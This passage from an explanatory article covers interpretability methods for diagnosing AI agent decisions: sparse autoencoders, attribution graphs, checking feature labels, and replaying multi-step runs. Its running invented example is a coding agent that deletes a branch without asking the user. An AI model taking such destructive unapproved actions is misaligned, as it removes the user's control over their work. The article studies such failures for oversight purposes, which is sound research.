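The Llama figures probably overstate the loss in normal use. The researchers kept 64 active features per token to make the models comparable, but the Llama SAE was designed for 192, and keeping more features generally made it easier to reach an informative bound. But they tested 32-token passages from ordinary web pages, while an agent's context can contain thousands of tokens of code, tool definitions and error messages. The pool of features also depends on the calibration text. The layer-30 SAE needed a feature from outside the pool on 25% of new passages with 280,000 tokens of calibration text, and on 0.3% with 2.24 million.

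Even a very low bound would not show whether any particular feature caused anything, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to prediction. The proxy depends only on the sum of the features. In the small example, the SAE built (2.2, 1.6) from one unit of (1, 0) and two units of (0.6, 0.8). Another SAE could build the same vector from 2.2 units of (1, 0) and 1.6 units of (0, 1). The two SAEs would give the same predictions and the same loss gap but different explanations to an engineer.

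### How attribution graphs work

Scores for one layer don't show what activated a feature. If the "branch looks stale" feature favoured a deletion, an engineer may want to know which words in the context activated it. An attribution graph traces influence from the prompt through the features of successive layers to the output. Much of the current method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic has since released a library that builds these graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's internal steps.

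The method starts with a replacement model. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoders trained to predict the MLPs' outputs. In their version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. For an 18-layer test model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, counting only prompts where the original was right and less than 80% confident.

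To explain a particular output, researchers build a local replacement model for that prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The local model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original model, but only for that input, because the errors are specific to it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

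The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. Since the other nonlinear parts are frozen, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Suppose "branch looks stale" receives 0.9 from a feature for old dates, −0.1 from one for recent activity and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 1.2, and the error node supplies a third of it. The trace stops there, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

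Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. The pruned graph typically has about 90% fewer nodes and accounts for 20% less of the model's behaviour. One of their graphs shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG".

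### How well a graph matches the model

The error terms guarantee the exact match on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that a graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. If 70% of the influence comes from one feature and the rest from errors, and half of that feature's input also comes from errors, the score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit for paths that reach an error node partway. One graph built with their transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, the same prompt gave 0.37 and 0.78.

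A graph could score well on both measures and still describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, gives this as the reason for removing features in the original model rather than in the replacement. When Ameisen and colleagues did so for pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The effects differed more after further layers, especially in size.

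The graphs also have gaps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an obfuscated request to write malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the refusal features became active. This kind of text was probably rare in the transcoder's training data, and much of what agents read may be rare there too.

Freezing attention leaves another gap in the graph. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option, because the model used attention to select it. An agent that picks one tool from a list does something similar. Its graph could trace the call to the tool's name in the list without showing why the model picked that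 name.

The transcoders can also oversimplify a mechanism. When the model was asked to complete an analogy about capitals, a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. Cross-layer transcoders reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the model itself uses that chain, the simpler graph is less faithful.

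### Removing a feature can change which others are active

Researchers who build attribution graphs usually assume that the features active before an intervention stay active after it. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested this assumption with pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These TopK SAEs compute a raw value for every feature, keep the $k$ largest positive values as coefficients and set the rest to zero. The SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

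Setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. A standard graph misses these changes in selection because it adjusts only the features that were already active. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted changes to all the raw values and then selects the top $k$ again.

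Li divided the error of each prediction by the size of the true change in coefficients, so predicting no change would score 1. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. But the ranking reversed when Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model to predict how its preference for the correct verb form would change. The average error in the logit difference was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect, which would have given an error of 0.237.

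A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an SAE keeps only the feature with the largest value. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has (0.6, 0.8), and each raw value is the dot product of the activation with the direction. The activation is (5, 2), so A's value is 5 and B's is 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The SAE keeps A and reconstructs (5, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2).

Removing a feature in an earlier layer changes the activation to (3, 2). A falls to 3 and B to 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, so the SAE selects B. The last column of the table adds the original error of (0, 2) to each graph's reconstruction, as in Li's test.

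| | Coefficients of A and B | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 0 and 3.4 | (3, 2) |
| Standard graph | 3 and 0 | (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2) |
| Margin graph | 0 and 3.4 | (2.04, 2.72) + (0, 2) = (2.04, 4.72) |

The margin graph gets the features right but the activation wrong, the reverse of the standard graph. Switching from A to B changes the reconstruction much more than the activation changed. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but the test left the error unchanged. Li found the same pattern in the public TopK SAEs, where the entering and leaving features typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own.

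The better graph depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know which features turn on or off should redo the feature selection. For the effect on the output, the standard graph was better in Li's test, but that test covered only one grammar task on one very small model. For a single decision, the safest option is to rerun the model with the feature removed. In Li's timing on a GPU, recomputing the next layer's coefficients exactly for 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

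Errors also build up if the engineer works through the layers one SAE at a time. Li predicted the features two layers ahead by decoding the predicted change at the middle layer and passing it to the next layer. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, which is about as bad as predicting no change. Skipping the middle SAE and following the activation itself reduced the error to 0.053.

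The type of SAE makes a large difference. With ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive value, a feature's coefficient grows gradually from zero rather than jumping. Features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, and the standard graph's error was 0.075. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used have a separate threshold for each feature, so their coefficients can jump too, but Li didn't measure how often they do.

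### A retrained SAE finds other features

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in this seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same matched feature in the other SAE. The paired SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M (32,768 features per SAE) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per SAE).

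Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE was active on something unrelated. So finding no active feature for concealment, for example, is weak evidence that the model did not represent it, because an SAE trained with another seed might have had such a feature.

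Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their figures are higher probably because they used a different model and smaller SAEs, and compared only the decoder directions.

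Stable features also mattered more to the model's predictions. Removing them from the reconstruction did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable features, a difference in number that roughly compensated for how rarely unstable features are active. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. The removal result suggests that the most important features in an attribution will often survive retraining, but it is an average over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter in a particular tool call.

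Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features reflect different ways of dividing the same part of the activation space. For example, if the model uses many directions within a plane, one SAE might cover it with features pointing north and east, and another with features pointing northeast and southeast. The two sets describe the same plane even though none of their features match. In the real SAEs, the unstable features spanned similar subspaces across seeds. An artificial dataset with known features produced the same pattern, although this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

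Training an SAE on more data makes its features more reproducible, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was modestly worse, but only 2% of features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. After 50 million, reconstruction was very close and 29% matched. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well.

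Suppose an engineer reports that the feature "deletion needs approval" counted against deleting the branch, and a retrained SAE has no such feature. The measured effect still stands. The engineer changed the activation along the feature's direction and the preference moved by 0.5, which anyone with the saved direction can repeat. But the retraining undermines any claim that this direction is one of the model's basic units, or that the list of features is the only correct one.

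Comparing two SAEs' lists of features by name can exaggerate how much they disagree. Li rewrote each feature from one SAE as a combination of a few features from another and checked how much of the first SAE's attribution graph this reproduced. The score was 0.85 out of 1 with all of the second SAE's features available, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Much of what seemed to be missing was therefore in features just below the cutoff. An engineer with two SAEs could compare these features too, and test whether removing corresponding groups of features from each SAE has the same effect on the decision.

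### Larger SAEs divide activations differently

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and that choice changes what the features represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 Small SAEs that had between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. If a feature improved it, that feature carried information the smaller SAE had missed. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

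Larger SAEs also merge concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use a single "blue square" feature, which training rewards because fewer features are active. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means that many features don't break down fully into such parts.

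The size of the SAE can change how an attribution ranks features. Suppose a blue square's colour and shape each add 1 to the agent's preference for it. A small SAE with separate features for colour and shape gives each a score of 1, while a larger SAE with a single feature for blue squares gives that feature a score of 2. A larger SAE can also lower scores by splitting features. A cause that scores 1 in a small SAE might become five narrower features that score 0.2 each, all of which would rank below an unrelated feature that scores 0.5. The total scores are the same in both SAEs, but a reader who looked only at the top feature would draw different conclusions.

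Ameisen and colleagues found a case of splitting when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each prompt had features that promoted the word, but no feature was active on all twelve. The researchers often group related features by hand before interpreting a graph, which they acknowledge takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Because of splitting, two agent runs that end in the same tool call for the same reason could have quite different lists of top features. Adding up the scores of related features would give a fairer comparison, as long as the engineer chooses the groups before seeing which ones support a favoured explanation.

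Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They still consider SAEs potentially useful.

### What SAEs still offer

The main alternative is a probe on the raw activations, which often predicts better, as it did for the tool decisions in Tatsat and Shater's study. But an engineer has to decide what a probe should detect and collect examples of it, and may not know what to look for after an unexpected action. An SAE provides candidates that nobody specified in advance, and Ameisen and colleagues regard this "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" as one of the main benefits of their graphs. Having engineers search for an unknown cause with each method would better test how much this helps.

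An SAE's error term also measures some of what its features miss. If the error term has 40% of the total score, the features leave a large part of the decision unexplained. A probe outputs only a single number, and even a confident prediction doesn't show how much of the activation the probe left out.

Better methods can also produce circuits that match a model more closely. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues linked SAE features across all the layers of image classifiers. They chose features by their influence on later features already in the circuit, and corrected for noise in the gradients. On their own, the chosen features reproduced 94.1% of a standard vision transformer's preference for the correct class, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A simpler selection of SAE features reproduced 64.9%, and the best neuron circuit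 reproduced 61.4%.

Kim and colleagues also tested the links inside the circuit by removing its features at one layer and measuring how much the activity of its later features fell. The average drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The circuit's features were nearly enough to produce the output, but the circuit explained less completely how one feature led to the next. The models tested were image classifiers, which give one answer per picture, so the figures may not carry over to a language model choosing a tool call.

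## Checking that a feature's label is right

Engineers rely on a feature's label to interpret it, so a wrong label gives them a false explanation even when the score is faithful. Suppose the feature labeled "deletion needs approval" in the branch example actually responds to the word "approval" anywhere, including in a log message about a loan. Its score of −0.5 would still be correct, because removing the feature would change the agent's preference by that amount. But an engineer would probably report that the agent knew deletion needed approval and deleted the branch anyway, when the agent may never have represented that rule.

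### Writing and scoring labels

People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models write most labels. Researchers run the model and its SAE over a large collection of text, find the passages where a feature is most active, and ask another model to summarise what those passages have in common. The strongest activations can be unrepresentative, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes passages from each quarter of the feature's active range.

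A judge model scores a label by using it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens activate it. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these scores with human scores and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

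A label can score well without being precise, because detection tests often compare activating passages with random ones. The label "deletion needs approval" would easily separate passages about approval from passages about cooking, even if the feature had nothing to do with deletion. A harder test replaces the random passages with ones where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

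Many features can also share one label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in two models. The labels came from research on circuits, much of it about grammar, which probably inflates these figures. Still, an engineer who refers to "the plural nouns feature" also needs to give its layer and number to identify it.

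The scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features per experiment, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and values near 0 mean almost none. When they randomly drew new activating examples, this measure fell between −0.08 and 0.35 for all four scores they tested in two models. Average scores barely changed, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

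Rewording the labels mattered much less for detection and simulation, with values between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was sensitive to wording, with values of only 0.24 and 0.27. Low values can also arise when features differ little in quality, so they don't prove that every score is mostly noise, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single label score for a single feature.

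### What activates a feature and what it does

Even a perfect score on these tests shows only that the label describes the text that activates the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition but makes the model write about war when strengthened. Either description alone would be misleading, but they make sense together because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

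Separate tests check the label against the inputs that activate the feature and against the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. In the output test, the model under study continues openings such as "I think" with the feature strengthened, then with each of two random features strengthened instead. A judge picks the set of continuations that best matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

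Labels based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and labels based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. These tests are fairly lenient, though. For example, the label "Deletion needs approval" could pass the input test even if the feature responded to every kind of approval.

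A feature's label can depend heavily on whether it is based on the text that activates the feature or on the feature's effect on the model's output. In OpenAI's study of misaligned chat models, Dupre la Tour and Mossing had GPT-5 describe the web passages that most activated the strongest feature, and it called them "long-form political argumentation". When they steered a model with the feature, GPT-5 described the completions as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The tokens most closely aligned with the feature's direction included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil".

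An engineer with only the first description might have concluded that political content was making the model misbehave, and perhaps removed political text from its training data. The second description fits the misbehaviour better. The two may be compatible, because heated political commentary is a common source of provocative text on the web. But strong steering can exaggerate what a feature does at its normal strength, so the second description, which is based on the model's output, needs checking too.

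Complete mismatches between a feature's input and output descriptions seem to be uncommon. Liu and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 215 features. In 63.7% of them, the meanings differed but were clearly connected. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". In another 7.0%, they found no connection, as with a feature that responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

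Features with related meanings can lead to different explanations of an agent's action. One feature that responds to cleanup requests might promote deleting things, while another might promote listing them for review. The label "cleanup" would fit both, but only the first would help explain the missing branch.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Labels for abstract behaviour are especially risky because the behaviour often comes with characteristic words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers might have labelled "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

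They suspected that SAE training favours stable cues, such as the word "wait", over the varied content that accompanies them. A small example shows why. Suppose an activation contains a cue of size 3 in one direction and reasoning content spread over 100 other directions, with size 0.3 in each. The squared sizes are equal, since 3² = 9 and 100 × 0.3² = 9. In an idealised SAE with perpendicular directions and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the best coefficient for a component of size $a$ is

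$$\max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

The cue keeps a coefficient of 2.5, while each of the other 100 coefficients becomes zero. The SAE's features then represent the cue but none of the reasoning, although the reasoning contributed half of the activation's squared length. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present this analysis to motivate their experiments rather than to describe training.

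The first experiment inserted words into text that contained no reasoning. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning data. They then put three of the tokens at the start of a web passage, scattered them through it, or replaced existing words with them. Other versions inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. If a feature represented reasoning, a few stray words should not activate it much.

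Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active in at least one version, counting effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. The table gives the two extremes, both for layer 22 and the same set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Large effect | Medium or small effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63 | 27 | 10 |

Taking the strongest result from several versions makes it easier for a feature to count as word-driven. Still, the large effects are good evidence that many candidates respond to particular words. They also show that a difference between two collections of text is weak evidence of what a feature means.

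For features that the inserted words did not activate, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. The procedure had four steps:

1. Gemini read the feature's top tokens and most activating passages, with its activity at each token, and proposed what pattern the feature detects.
2. It wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. This counted as a false positive if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
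3. It rewrote the most activating reasoning passages in different words while keeping their content. A rewrite counted as a false negative if the activity fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature using all the evidence.

None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given", even when no reasoning followed.

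This standard is strict, since a search over ten rounds might find three failures of each kind for many features with useful labels. The result therefore does not mean that all labels are worthless. It also concerns only single features, and Ma and colleagues leave open that a model may spread reasoning over many of them. The features can still affect the output. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of them in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

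The same problem could easily affect labels such as "deception" or "concealment" in an agent's attribution. An agent's context often contains words like "hidden", "secret" and "bypass" for ordinary technical reasons. Before reporting that a concealment feature contributed to an action, an engineer should check whether a configuration file containing the word "secret" also activates the feature.

### Similar text that fails to activate a feature

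A label can fit every passage that activates a feature and also fit passages that don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating passages per feature and asked it for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

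In a test of 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

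The new passages were good imitations. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. However, Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that need a long context, and both kinds might matter a lot in agent runs.

Low sensitivity is a particular problem for explanations that rely on a feature being inactive. If the "deletion needs approval" feature was inactive when the agent deleted the branch, the agent might have missed the rule, or it might have represented the rule through another feature because the instruction used slightly different words. The engineer can test this by running the model on the actual instruction and several paraphrases, and checking whether the feature activates.

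### Reading labels from the model's weights

Researchers can also describe a feature without collecting text that activates it. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that token, so the dot product of that vector and a feature's direction estimates how much the feature promotes the token. Comparing the encoder's weights for the feature with the input tokens' vectors shows which tokens should activate it.

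Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used these comparisons to find features that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "ice". About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B qualified, though the exact shares depend on cutoffs the researchers chose. As expected, removing these features changed the logit of each feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that did not qualify.

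This method works less well for some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer features promoted a coherent group of tokens, although many responded to particular input tokens. If the tokens an early feature promotes seem unrelated, the reason may simply be that the feature affects the output indirectly.

Other features mainly influence which tokens the next layer attends to. When Liu and Deng removed features whose weights suggested this role, attention changed much more than when they removed matched features. A description of the text that activates such a feature would not mention this role. If an agent uses attention to pick a tool from a list, the feature could matter a great deal to that choice even if its label is only "punctuation".

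Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to write labels from feature directions alone. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it read a fixed prompt, then trained the later layers to produce the feature's existing label. After training on 48,000 examples, the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, produced labels that agreed with the existing ones for 52.3% and 56.1% of features in two samples from the whole SAE. Agreement was 80.5% in a sample of low-numbered features, which this SAE's training prioritises. Without the labelling training, agreement was at most 2.5%.

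But the existing labels were based on text that activates the features, so agreement with them doesn't show that the new labels are correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement also gives little reason to expect the new labels to better describe a feature's effect on the output, because the model learned to imitate descriptions of the input. In some cases that Meng and colleagues selected, the new label was more precise. One feature's existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new one was "forever", the word that consistently activated the feature most strongly. The method could quickly provide a second label to compare with the existing one, but it can't establish whether either is correct.

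### Why careful labels can score badly

In a project for the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B from three sources: Delphi, a widely used labelling library; an AI agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model; and human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer.

The headline results are 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' 58% is a detection score, while the other two are averages of three scores. The gap is smaller when averages are used for all three, but the experts still score lowest.

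| Labels from | Detection | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, and that the quality of SAE features may limit the scores more than the labelling method does. Many features have no clean description that fits both their strongest activations and their weak ones, which are much noisier.

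Their examples point at least as much to a problem with the scoring. An expert labeled one feature as responding to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and that label scored 59% in detection. Delphi's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. The expert label for another feature described its output, as predicting a next token related to applications, and scored 55%. Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently applied labels with several conditions poorly, and a stronger judge might do better.

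Parkhamchuk and Payne had also checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of the same SAE by hand, and 19 failed. Seven of those didn't capture when the feature activates, seven missed that the feature is mainly about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. The agent had tools for finding output effects but rarely used them, because they didn't improve its score. A label optimised for a detection score can therefore be less useful in an incident report than a lower-scoring one.

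### A routine for checking one label

An engineer usually needs to check only the few labels that the explanation depends on. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so even investigating ten labels thoroughly with an automated agent would be inexpensive. The check for "deletion needs approval" could go as follows.

1. Test near misses. Write ten passages that fit the label and ten that almost do, such as a loan awaiting approval or a deletion that needs none. Use text like the agent's own context, including tool results and code, because a label based on web pages may not hold there. Liu and colleagues require at least 80% of the fitting passages to activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses not to. If nine of the fitting passages activate it but so do six of the near misses, the label is too narrow.
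2. Insert the trigger words. Find the words that activate the feature most and put them into unrelated text. Then rewrite the passage that activated it in the agent's run without those words. If "approval" activates the feature in a recipe and the rewritten rule does not, the feature is probably detecting the word.
3. Steer. Strengthen and weaken the feature within its normal range, at the saved decision and in a few other contexts, and read what the model writes. Use the same controls as for testing a score.
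4. State both descriptions, with the feature's layer and number, and revise the label if either test contradicts it.

In this example, the input description might become "mentions of approval, whether or not they concern deletion", and the output description "makes the agent more likely to ask the user a question". The score of −0.5 then supports a narrower explanation than the original label suggested, which is that something in the context mentioned approval and this made the agent somewhat more likely to ask. It is still unclear whether the agent had registered that this deletion needed approval.

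## Explaining a run of many steps

An attribution explains one pass through the model, but an agent's mistake may begin many steps before the action that does the damage. Suppose the coding agent deleted the branch at step 6 because it was following a plan it wrote at step 4. Correct scores for step 6 would mostly point to features that respond to the plan, without showing where the plan came from.

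Replay can connect the two steps. An engineer restores the agent's context at some point in the run, lets the model continue from there and looks at what happens. Together with attribution, this gives a procedure for working backwards:

1. Replay the run many times from successive points and count how often the outcome occurs. Find the step after which it became much more likely.
2. Compute an attribution for the decision at that step.
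3. Add up the scores within each passage of the context to see which passage carried most of the influence. Remove that passage and replay, to check that it mattered.
4. Go back to the step that brought the passage into the context, and repeat.

The engineer can stop when they reach text from outside the agent or a decision that nobody would want changed. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, so the full procedure is still only a proposal.

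### A worked example

The counts and scores in this example are invented. A user asks the agent to tidy a repository before a release, and at step 6 the agent deletes the branch without asking. The engineer replays the run 100 times from each point, keeping the original steps up to that point and letting the model redo the rest.

| Steps kept | What the last kept step did | Replays that delete the branch without asking |
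|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| 1 | Listed the branches | 5 |
| 1–2 | Opened a maintenance log | 31 |
| 1–3 | Looked up the branch's last commit | 33 |
| 1–4 | Wrote a plan calling old branches "cleared for removal" | 88 |
| 1–5 | Looked up the delete command | 90 |

Keeping step 4 has the largest effect, raising the count from 33 to 88. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for the two rates are roughly 25–43% and 80–93%. Step 2 also matters, but the changes at steps 1, 3 and 5 are too small to distinguish from noise.

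The agent wrote its plan at step 4, so the engineer has to explain text rather than a tool call. In many replays of step 4, the plan contains "ask the user first", so the engineer uses this wording as the alternative and computes attribution scores for the model's preference for "cleared for removal" over it. The scores add up to +1.4 for the maintenance log, +0.3 for the list of branches, +0.2 for the user's request and +0.5 for reconstruction errors. Most of the log's +1.4 comes from one line, "old branches cleared for removal", which a colleague wrote last year about other branches.

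Adding up scores by passage can mislead because, by a middle layer, some of the log's influence may already have moved to later tokens. The engineer therefore deletes the line and replays the run from step 3, and the count falls from 31 to 6. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents the same way, deleting one retrieved document at one step and reusing the logged run up to that point.

The line entered the context at step 2, when the agent opened the log. Opening a log before a cleanup is sensible, and a person wrote the line, so the search for a cause can end there. The agent seems to have applied an old permission to a new branch. But even with the line present, 67 of the 100 replays that redid step 4 did not delete the branch. The line made the deletion more likely, and random sampling determined whether it happened. Attribution scores can help explain the probability the model gave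 the plan, but not why it sampled that plan in this run.

### Deciding which step was responsible

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks instead for the point of commitment, the latest step at which redrawing the agent's decision still reliably changes the outcome. For each step, the method redraws the decision from the same model, lets the run continue many times and compares the results with the original outcome. In the invented example, the point of commitment is step 6, because redoing it avoids the deletion in 10 of 100 replays. This would help an engineer decide where to put a confirmation prompt, but the mistake entered the run earlier.

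Shah needs such a rule because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial run of four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1. The second step is a retrieval, and the fourth copies its value 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values, while the first and third steps affect nothing. Suppose the retrieval and the fourth step both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval and everything after it lowers the average outcome to 0.5, and so does redrawing the irrelevant first step and everything after it.

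Comparing neighbouring points, as in the worked example, avoids this problem. The expected outcome in Mahale's run is 0.5 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.95 after the retrieval, 0.95 after the third step and 1 at the end. The first and third steps, which are irrelevant, don't change the expected outcome.

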